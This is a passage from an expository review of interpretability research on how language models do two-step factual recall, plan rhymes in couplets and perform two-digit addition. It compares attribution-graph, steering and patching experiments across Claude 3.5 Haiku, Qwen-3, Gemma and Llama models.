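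Other substitutes also worked, including some places that are not US states, but those needed stronger injections to change the answer. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up. If so, whatever part of the model uses the Texas features responds best to states, which would make sense because the question asks about a state. The paper applies the same idea to medical prompts, where the unstated fact is a diagnosis.

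### Why the swap is better evidence than inhibition

Inhibiting the "Texas" features could make "Austin" less likely even if those features represented the American South, or something the model needs for any question about places. Swapping them for "California" features tests a much narrower prediction, that the model will answer "Sacramento". If the swap had only removed the information about the state, and the model then picked one of the other 49 state capitals at random, it would answer "Sacramento" about 2% of the time.

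A larger experiment shows that losing the original answer can be weak evidence of what the altered features represent. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran swaps on Gemma-2-2B in four subject areas: state capitals, authors, company founders and painters. For each swap, they also altered a random set of features, matched to the labelled set in number and layers. In three of the four areas, the random changes suppressed the original answer more than changes to the labelled features did, but they didn't lead the model to any particular new answer.

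Swapping the labelled features switched the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Swapping random features did so in 0.7% of pairs, and swapping features chosen for their influence in the graph, regardless of meaning, did so in 4.2%. The labels therefore pick out features that matter for the answer. Swaps worked about as well for authors (77.8%) but much less well for founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%).

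The 72.8% figure is weaker evidence about the intermediate step than it seems. Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations for each pair, swapping features for the city, the state, the capital or any mixture of them, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. When the default strength failed, they also searched for one that worked. Some successes came from injecting features for the target capital itself, which could produce the new answer without a second hop. The Dallas experiment is cleaner in this respect, because Lindsey and colleagues injected the state features and left "say Sacramento" alone.

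Even so, the California features might promote "Sacramento" regardless of the question. Inhibiting "say a capital" provides evidence against this, since it shows that the answer also depends on what the prompt asks for. A more direct test would be to inject the same California features into a prompt that asks for the state's largest city and see whether the model answers "Los Angeles".

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, studied the Dallas question in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Software grouped the neurons into 64 clusters and labelled them. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers set a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the request for a capital, the model apparently answered with the bridge entity, which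 is hard to explain if it had only a shortcut.

Setting another cluster, "Dallas Texas", to zero had a weaker effect. "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, so "Austin" was still the top answer. Other clusters may also have represented the state, or a shortcut may have compensated. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the cluster mixes the city with the state. Setting neurons to zero is also a gentler intervention than the negative multiples used on Haiku.

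### The shortcut beside the two-step path

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning in the Dallas case "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". The model has direct paths from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas.

The claim that a step through Texas helped produce the answer still stands. But the shortcut might have been enough by itself, which undermines the stronger claim that the model answered "Austin" because it worked out the state, if "because" means that it would otherwise have failed.

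The swap left the Dallas features active, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin" when the model wrote "Sacramento". The state features can therefore outweigh the shortcut. But the researchers had also pushed the Texas features below zero, which works against "Austin", and had chosen how strongly to activate the California features, so the swap doesn't show whether the state features or the shortcut contributed more in the original run.

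To separate the effects of the two paths, an experimenter would need to block the shortcut and leave the rest running, then do the reverse. Blocking the shortcut would mean cutting the effect of the Dallas features on "say Austin" while preserving their effect on "Texas". Inhibiting the Dallas features themselves would disrupt both paths. Some direct paths in the graph also may not be real shortcuts, because the transcoder may have collapsed several steps into one, as in the Copenhagen example.

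### How common two-step recall is

The Dallas question is easy and relies on two very well-known facts. Researchers have tried for several years to measure how often models combine facts this way, and the answer has changed as models have improved.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt referred indirectly to him than when it referred to someone else. For the second, they artificially increased that recall and checked whether the model made better use of what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found the two-step pathway in more than 80% of prompts. This is far above chance, since each test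 checks only whether a quantity increases, and random changes should pass both about a quarter of the time. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for the weaker second hop. For a query such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the models resolved the performer to John Lennon in their early layers and began to resolve his spouse only in later ones. By then, the computation may already have passed the layers that store the fact about Lennon's spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the model from there. In the most favourable setting, more than half of the queries that the model had got wrong were corrected by at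 least one such copy.

Neither of these results shows how often a correct answer comes from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a test that excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, and removed cases where a model could guess. Among questions where a model knew both separate facts, the best models combined them correctly about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Texas is more like a country than a year, so the Dallas question may well be of the kind that models answer more reliably. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts are removed.

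The most controlled test uses invented facts, which no model can have been trained on before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could not combine two invented facts learned separately, a failure known as the two-hop curse. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. This second result is strong evidence of latent two-step reasoning, because nothing in the training data links the first entity to the answer.

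Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but to take "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Without written reasoning, nothing converts one form into the other. Later experiments fit this explanation. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic data could combine separately learned facts once the training also included the trivial task of mapping each bridge entity to itself. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an output when the second hop needs an entity as input. Facts stored in the input form combined more often than the model's own knowledge did. The curse therefore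 looks like a result of how researchers taught the invented facts, and is weaker evidence about facts like the location of Dallas.

Newer models also do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Few texts would connect these facts, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer without chain of thought (writing out their reasoning). Some runs added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which carries no information but gives the model more token positions at which to compute.

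| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead started the answer for the model and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, which leaves a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

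Recall seems to be a larger obstacle than chaining. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas trace, scored very low on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. It can evidently take two steps when both are familiar, but this ability doesn't extend far beyond such cases. Greenblatt left out questions whose first hop is so familiar that the model can treat it as part of reading the words, as when "17th US president" immediately suggests Andrew Johnson. Dallas might be a similar case, with the model treating being in Texas as part of what "Dallas" means. The first hop would then be real but very short.

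Models also may not always take the hops in the order shown in the Dallas diagram. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that recall is spread over layers and token positions, with early and late hops each making the other more likely, though it leaves open how much the recall across positions affects the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles in which Gemma-2-27B has to infer from examples that, say, each city goes with the capital of its country. A small number of attention heads were mainly responsible for identifying the country. Graphs with fixed attention patterns can only partly explain this kind of step.

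### What remains unexplained inside a hop

In the replacement model, the transcoder's weights directly supply the connection that the diagram shows as an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas". The arrow doesn't explain how the original model's neurons store or retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain one such lookup down to the level of neurons. They chose the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays, and isolated the five MLP layers that did most of the recall in a trained language model. These layers take the combined tokens of an athlete's name and produce a representation from which the sport is easy to read. The layers did this with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The researchers had the inputs, the outputs and every weight in between, and they ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the layers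 worked, but they judged that they had mostly failed in their ambitious aim of reverse-engineering the lookup.

Part of the difficulty is probably that facts like these are arbitrary. Addition follows a rule that a researcher can hope to find inside the model, but nothing about the name "Dallas" implies Texas. If a model stores thousands of such pairs across the same neurons, there may be no simpler procedure to find, and an explanation might be little more than the list of facts.

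A single hop can also have several parts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that add up to promote the correct answer. The second hop of the Dallas case looks similar. The Texas features promote words connected with Texas, the "say a capital" features promote capitals, and "Austin" gets support from both. If this is right, "Texas, therefore Austin" is slightly inaccurate, because the model may never look up the capital of Texas as a single fact. It may instead produce the word that both sets of associations support. Swapping in California would produce "Sacramento" either way, so that test can't distinguish the two explanations.

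Of the four demands, the Dallas explanation best meets the contrastive one, because the swap shows why the model wrote "Austin" and not "Sacramento". It is also faithful in its broad predictions about interventions. It is intelligible at the level of whole facts, but it does not explain how the model looks up each fact. It is weakest on sufficiency. In a hand-labelled diagram of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo found that only 30% of the prompt's influence on the output flowed through the labelled groups.

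## Planning ahead in rhyming poetry

In the Dallas question, the Texas features affect only the next token. A rhyming couplet gives a model a reason to represent a word well before writing it. The second line has to make sense and end on a rhyme, and each word before the rhyme limits which rhymes will fit. The model could ignore the rhyme until it nears the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyme word first and write the line to fit it.

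Lindsey and colleagues expected to find the first strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" and found features for it that were active before the model had written any of the second line.

### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen later built a definition on this result. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It is planning if it has an internal representation of some word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

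- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that licenses $t$, meaning text that $t$ fits into.

Because $k$ must be greater than 1, predicting the next token doesn't count. The second condition excludes much more. While reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". That would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so representing "Austin" does nothing to prepare the text for that word.

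The main alternative to planning is improvisation. An improvising model writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then retrieves the sound it has to match and picks a word that fits both the sound and the sentence. Its couplets could be as good as a planning model's, so reading the poems isn't enough to tell which method a model used.

A model's state can also predict a later word without causing it. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read many future tokens from its state, but the task needs no plan. In a less trivial test, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to guess the animal from the model's state at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probes did fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers copied that state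 from one prompt into another, the models they tested switched to the first prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal also did little to narrow down which animal would follow. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

A model that has just read a line ending in "light" probably represents the sound "-ight" at that point, and altering this representation should change the rhyme in the next line. But the rhyme would also change in a model that improvises, because it later retrieves the same sound from the text it has already read. A representation of "rabbit" is better evidence of a plan, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

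### The starving rabbit

In the attribution graph for "rabbit", features on the token "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These features activate others for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token between the two lines. The candidate features feed into "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme. The full graph also contains features that favour words with an "ab" sound, matching "grab".

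Lindsey and colleagues tested this by altering features on the newline token. Suppressing the candidate words or the rhyme, or injecting different ones, strongly changed the probability of the final word. In one of these interventions, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" found in another poem. They repeated this intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the final word only at the newline.

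This makes the newline a planning site, a position whose internal state causally determines a word that the model writes several tokens later. The result is also evidence that the "green" feature does not just push the model towards the word "green" wherever it is active. If it did, injecting it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

The evidence for backward planning comes from an earlier word in the line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed from "like a starving", which sets up an animal, to "a powerful", which sets up something like a habit. If the model only chose its last word on reaching it, we would not expect suppressing "rabbit"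 to remove the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme.

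The 70% figure measures only forward planning, because it counts final words whether or not the rest of the line suits them. "Verdant" and "lone white" clearly suit the words that end their lines. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line prepares for "green". The figure may also be slightly too high, since one line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

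The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. More tracing with the same transcoder would probably not show which explanation is right, because the graph would lack a planned-word feature in both cases.

### Late retrieval in Qwen-3

Later studies used models with public weights. Hanna and Ameisen traced five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders.

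The researchers first looked for the shortest possible plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant", so it needs some representation of the noun to choose the article reliably. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. These effects shrank when the researchers froze all the other features, so the influence probably runs largely through intermediate features such as "say an", rather than just a fixed association between "accountant" and "an". This result meets both conditions, though only across a gap of one word.

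For couplets, they collected 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen model and had each model write a second line. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and the largest about 60%. The researchers then traced the rhyme word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

In the larger models, the graphs showed a process much closer to improvisation, with little sign of a plan when the model begins the second line. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The rhyme sound stored there, such as "-ayed", is then carried to the second line, where it makes a rhyming word more likely.

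Several interventions support this account. Suppressing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line made every model except the smallest rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets it had previously rhymed correctly. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line brought the rhyme forward by more than two words, and sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These experiments also address why attention goes back to the end of the first line, which the rabbit graph leaves out.

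To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original ones by −3 and adding those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and it meets their definition, but an improvising model that retrieves the sound late would pass the same test.

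The test for backward planning is therefore more informative. It used second lines that the model had written with and without the new rhyme features. The last word of each line was removed, and the model completed both lines while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing the altered line, it should have produced the rhyme more often from that line than from the original, but it did so about equally often from both.

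However, the middle of the line had changed. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the altered line departed from the original sooner than random sampling would explain. So the rhyme features influenced the wording, but they didn't clearly make the new rhyme fit better, which backward planning also requires.

In a small minority of couplets, however, a feature for a specific word was active shortly before the word itself. For example, a "say night" feature was active before "in the night". The researchers boosted these features in fragments of children's stories and checked whether the model wrote the word, adapted the text leading up to it and stayed coherent. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs met all three criteria.

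### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and trained no transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal state at the end of 85 first lines for each rhyme and took the difference:

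$$s_{\text{-ing} \to \text{-ight}} = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average state at a chosen layer and position. They added the vector $s$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, then let the model write the second line. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

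Steering at the last word worked in every model. In all but two models, both among the weakest at rhyming, it worked about as often as the model rhymed without steering. As with the Qwen features, a model that improvised its rhymes rather than planning them could respond the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore added a regeneration test for backward planning. They took a second line that the model had written, deleted its last word, and removed the first line so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. They then had the model supply the missing word. If the rest of the line had prepared for a word such as "trick", the model should still tend to choose a word ending in "-ick". All 23 models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance, as estimated from how often the other families appeared. When a model had been steered toward a new rhyme while writing the line,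 it returned to that rhyme at about the same rate.

This is decent evidence that the text leads towards the rhyme, but a shared subject could also explain it. Words that rhyme sometimes share a subject, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. A vector averaged over lines that end in "-ight" may carry some of that subject, and a line about darkness makes "night" likely whether or not the model has planned a sound. This explanation is less plausible for rhyme families such as "-ip" and "-it". In Gemma 3 27B, the steered and unsteered rates were close across the rhyme families.

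Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters, but Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in couplets from models of up to 14 billion parameters. Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

In the Qwen experiment, the first line remained in the prompt and strong steering continued while the model finished the line. Either could have masked a small contribution from the words in between. The regeneration test removes both, so it can detect a much weaker tendency. The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen altered only the rhyme features that a search rule could identify, and they say the rule missed many. A difference of averages captures whatever separates the two sets of lines, including information that no feature represents. The most likely explanation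 is that the wording of Qwen's lines slightly favours their rhymes, but that this matters little while the model can still attend to the first line.

Steering a model toward a rhyme family is also easier than steering it toward a single word. Maar and colleagues tried to make two Gemma models end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, after a first line that ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so steering toward a different rhyme sound wouldn't help the model pick one over the other. Steering on the newline changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that plans for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Haiku. Their vectors came from only a handful of prompts, so better vectors might have a larger effect.

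### Where the rhyme is readable and where it takes effect

The newline result from Haiku was unusual. Maar and colleagues found that newline steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Sparse autoencoder features show a matching difference between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model has a feature that is active on words ending in "-ight". In Gemma 2, this feature is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the one after the second, where no further rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1, the feature is no more active on the newline after an "-ight" line than on a word from another rhyme family.

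In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked separately whether a researcher can decode the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline and whether that state causes the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

For decoding, they trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word that the model would go on to write. Probes on the newline did better than probes on the first token of the second line, and the gap tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. The rhyme word was on average eight tokens away, and probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the newline doesn't carry information about everything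 to come.

For causation, they used activation patching, which copies the internal state at one position from a run on a different prompt. They paired first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with the same line ending in "fear", and measured how often the copied state made the model rhyme with the second version. One successful completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". With the state copied at every layer, the largest models and Gemma-3 12B gave these results:

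| Model | Rhyme changed by the last word's state | Rhyme changed by the newline's state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other ten models, changing the newline's state changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. So a researcher can read the rhyme from the newline's state in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, but changing that state has almost no effect on the output. The rhyme information may be there only because the newline attends to the word before it.

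Copying one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3 27B differs. In its early layers, replacing the state at the last word usually changes the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect drops sharply, and replacing the state at the newline changes the rhyme instead, most often at layer 33 (63% of the time). Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Patching only that route changed the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect of replacing the newline state. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

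The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per condition. The 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. Steering vectors, tested on many more prompts, gave the same contrast between the three families' largest models.

Even if the newline causally affects the rhyme, it may not be essential. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the newline, the model could still plan well, apparently by using the last word instead. It also kept most of this ability when they blocked only the last word, but its rhyming got much worse when they blocked both. Regeneration scores were highest when neither was blocked, so both positions contribute. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read from both positions accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering at a chosen point in each of four couplets.

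Ma and Rui test only whether the copied state changes the final rhyme, so they establish less than the rabbit experiment did. Their planning site meets the forward condition for a sound, but their test doesn't show that the state represents a particular word or that the model writes the rest of the line to lead up to one.

### Model size, model family or method

The later studies support part of the original account. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also have a newline state that controls the coming rhyme, and two research groups found it in Gemma 3 27B using different data. The regeneration test suggests that in many models, lines often lead towards their rhymes. None of the three studies reproduces the strongest part of the Haiku result, in which a plan for one word at the newline shaped the wording of the whole line.

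Most of the language models tested do not plan their rhymes at the newline. Most open models depend mainly on the last word of the first line, and at least in Qwen-3, the rhyme seems to enter the second line late.

Size explains some of the variation. Within Gemma-3, the 27-billion-parameter model has the newline site, but the 1, 4 and 12 billion models don't. Family must matter too, because Gemma 2 has the site at 9 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 lacks it at 70 billion. Ma and Rui don't settle what makes Gemma-3 27B different. One visible difference between the families is that Gemma splits the comma and newline at the end of a line into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. That can't explain the site by itself, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split them the same way and don't have it.

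The choice of method matters less for locating the plan, since patching and steering give consistent results about the newline. It matters much more for backward planning, where the stricter test found little and the more sensitive one found some in every model. For plans about single words, it is still unclear why the results for Haiku and the open models differ. Haiku may plan in a way that these open models do not, or a transcoder feature for "rabbit" may be a more precise tool than a vector averaged from a few prompts.

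### How far the case explains the couplet

The couplet comes closest to meeting the contrastive demand, which is to explain why the model wrote one word and not another. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active as candidates, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit". The explanation therefore rests on a choice between alternatives that the model itself represented. It is less clear why "rabbit" was the stronger candidate, though the carrot is an obvious possible reason.

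The evidence that the explanation is faithful is stronger here than in the Dallas case in one important respect, because the explanation correctly predicted where an intervention would work and that changing the planned word would change earlier words as well as the last one. An intervention that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce "His hunger was a powerful habit". The result from 25 other poems shows that the intervention generalises, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have planned this way in all of them without the injection.

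The account is easy to understand because its main parts are words that readers recognise. Sufficiency is again the weakest point, since Lindsey and colleagues report no figure for how much of the line the planned words explain, and "His hunger" would suit many endings. Attention also has to carry the plan from the newline to later positions, and their graph takes those attention patterns as given.

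## Algorithms and heuristics in addition and counting

Addition, unlike writing a couplet, has one right answer and a well-known rule for finding it, so researchers can compare what a model does with what the rule requires. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95", they found several partial calculations running in parallel instead of the method schools teach.

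### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that treats every input in its range the same way and always gives the right answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes schoolbook addition, for example, as a chain of variables, using the sum 57 + 66. The units digits give a 3 and a carry of 1, and the tens digits plus the carry give the 12 at the front of 123. If a model adds this way, some internal state should represent the carry. Researchers can test this by switching that state off, which should change the model's answer from 123 to 113.

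A heuristic is a rule of thumb that applies only to some inputs and narrows down the answer without settling it, such as "two numbers near 50 add up to about 100". Enough overlapping heuristics can give the right answer every time, as can memorised answers, so a high score on two-digit sums doesn't show which method a model uses. It is more informative to test whether the model computes the same intermediate quantity, such as the carry, for different inputs, and whether its method still works on inputs unlike those in training.

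### Two routes to 95

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other route deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature promotes others for sums that end in 5. The routes meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the output. (Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of middling precision.)

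Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they can, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first route puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. If it only narrowed the sum to between 83 and 102, both 85 and 95 would fit.

The estimate therefore has to be finer than rounding to the nearest ten. Rounding turns 36 + 59 into 40 + 60. Each number could be off by 5, so the true sum could be from 90 to 110, and both 95 and 105 in that range end in 5. If one number is known to be within 2 of 36 and the other within 2 of 60, the sum is between 92 and 100, and only 95 fits.

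This method needs no carry. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit is 9 rather than 8 because 6 + 9 is more than ten. Here, the estimate of the sum's size already includes that extra ten. The last-digit route needs a memorised table of one-digit sums, but that table has only 55 entries if order doesn't matter.

### Operand plots

Researchers can label a feature involved in two-digit addition without relying on passages of text, because they can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. An operand plot shows the results on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each point shows how active the feature is on the "=" token for that sum. The plot describes the feature's behaviour completely on this set of prompts.

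Different kinds of feature produce different shapes. The idealised examples below assume a feature that is either on or off.

| Shape in the plot | What the feature responds to | Sums it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | The first number is 36 | 100 |
| Evenly spaced dots | The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 |
| Evenly spaced diagonal lines | The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
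| One diagonal band | The sum is between 88 and 97 | 935 |

The last two shapes overlap in a single diagonal, which contains the 96 sums that equal 95.

The plots also exposed mistakes that Ameisen and colleagues had made when working from text examples alone. They had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for "sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to follow it. They had also struggled to distinguish features that estimate size at different scales. Some features had seemed to respond only to a few particular numbers because those numbers were common in the data.

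### Why the model needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 plus 9" feature a lookup-table feature. It responds to a property of the two inputs and promotes a property of their sum. A short proof rules out a simpler design that skips this step and connects the input numbers directly to a feature for the sum.

If a feature's inputs come separately from the two numbers $a$ and $b$, the total that has to pass its threshold has the form

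$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. Now suppose that one feature is active whenever the sum is 5. It must be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Adding those two totals gives

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one of the totals on the right must pass it too, because the two pairs have the same sum. So the feature must also be active on 1 + 3, which is 4, or on 2 + 4, which is 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

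A feature that is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 avoids the problem. It is active on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, and swapping their second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which also fit the description. A later step can then combine "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and the other such pairs into "sum ends in 5". A lookup feature that covers both orders needs a further step, because swapping the second numbers of 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 gives 6 + 6 and 9 + 9, neither of which fits.

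The constraint also applies to ordinary neurons, because they add up their inputs before applying a nonlinear function. A network built this way needs some intermediate step between the numbers and any exact property of their sum. Finding a lookup step therefore doesn't show that the model memorised something it could have calculated instead.

### What happens when researchers alter the routes

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the activation of each group of features in turn. Inhibiting the features for a last digit weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for approximate size did the opposite. When they reversed the "6 plus 9" features, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, which suggests that the size estimate is precise enough for the method to work.

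The exact answers are harder to interpret. The model confidently answered 98 when "ends in 6" was suppressed. The tens digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6, which ends in 2, and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

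Both answers are in the nineties, as the two-route account predicts when only the last-digit route fails. The account doesn't predict which last digit the model will then output. If the last digits were random, at least one of the two would match the "added to itself" rule 19% of the time, so one match and one miss is hardly evidence for the rule.

### The same feature in other contexts

Swapping features provides a stronger test, as it did for Texas and California. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts without a written sum. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict that this observation would end at minute 45.

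Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The graph for this prediction contained five features that also appeared in the plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This time the last digit matched the account, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

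The model can also use a sum without writing it. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer "9" by default. Other features activate when the expression has a further step, and the "4 + 5" features then also feed the multiplication. How the model determines that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add, remains unexplained.

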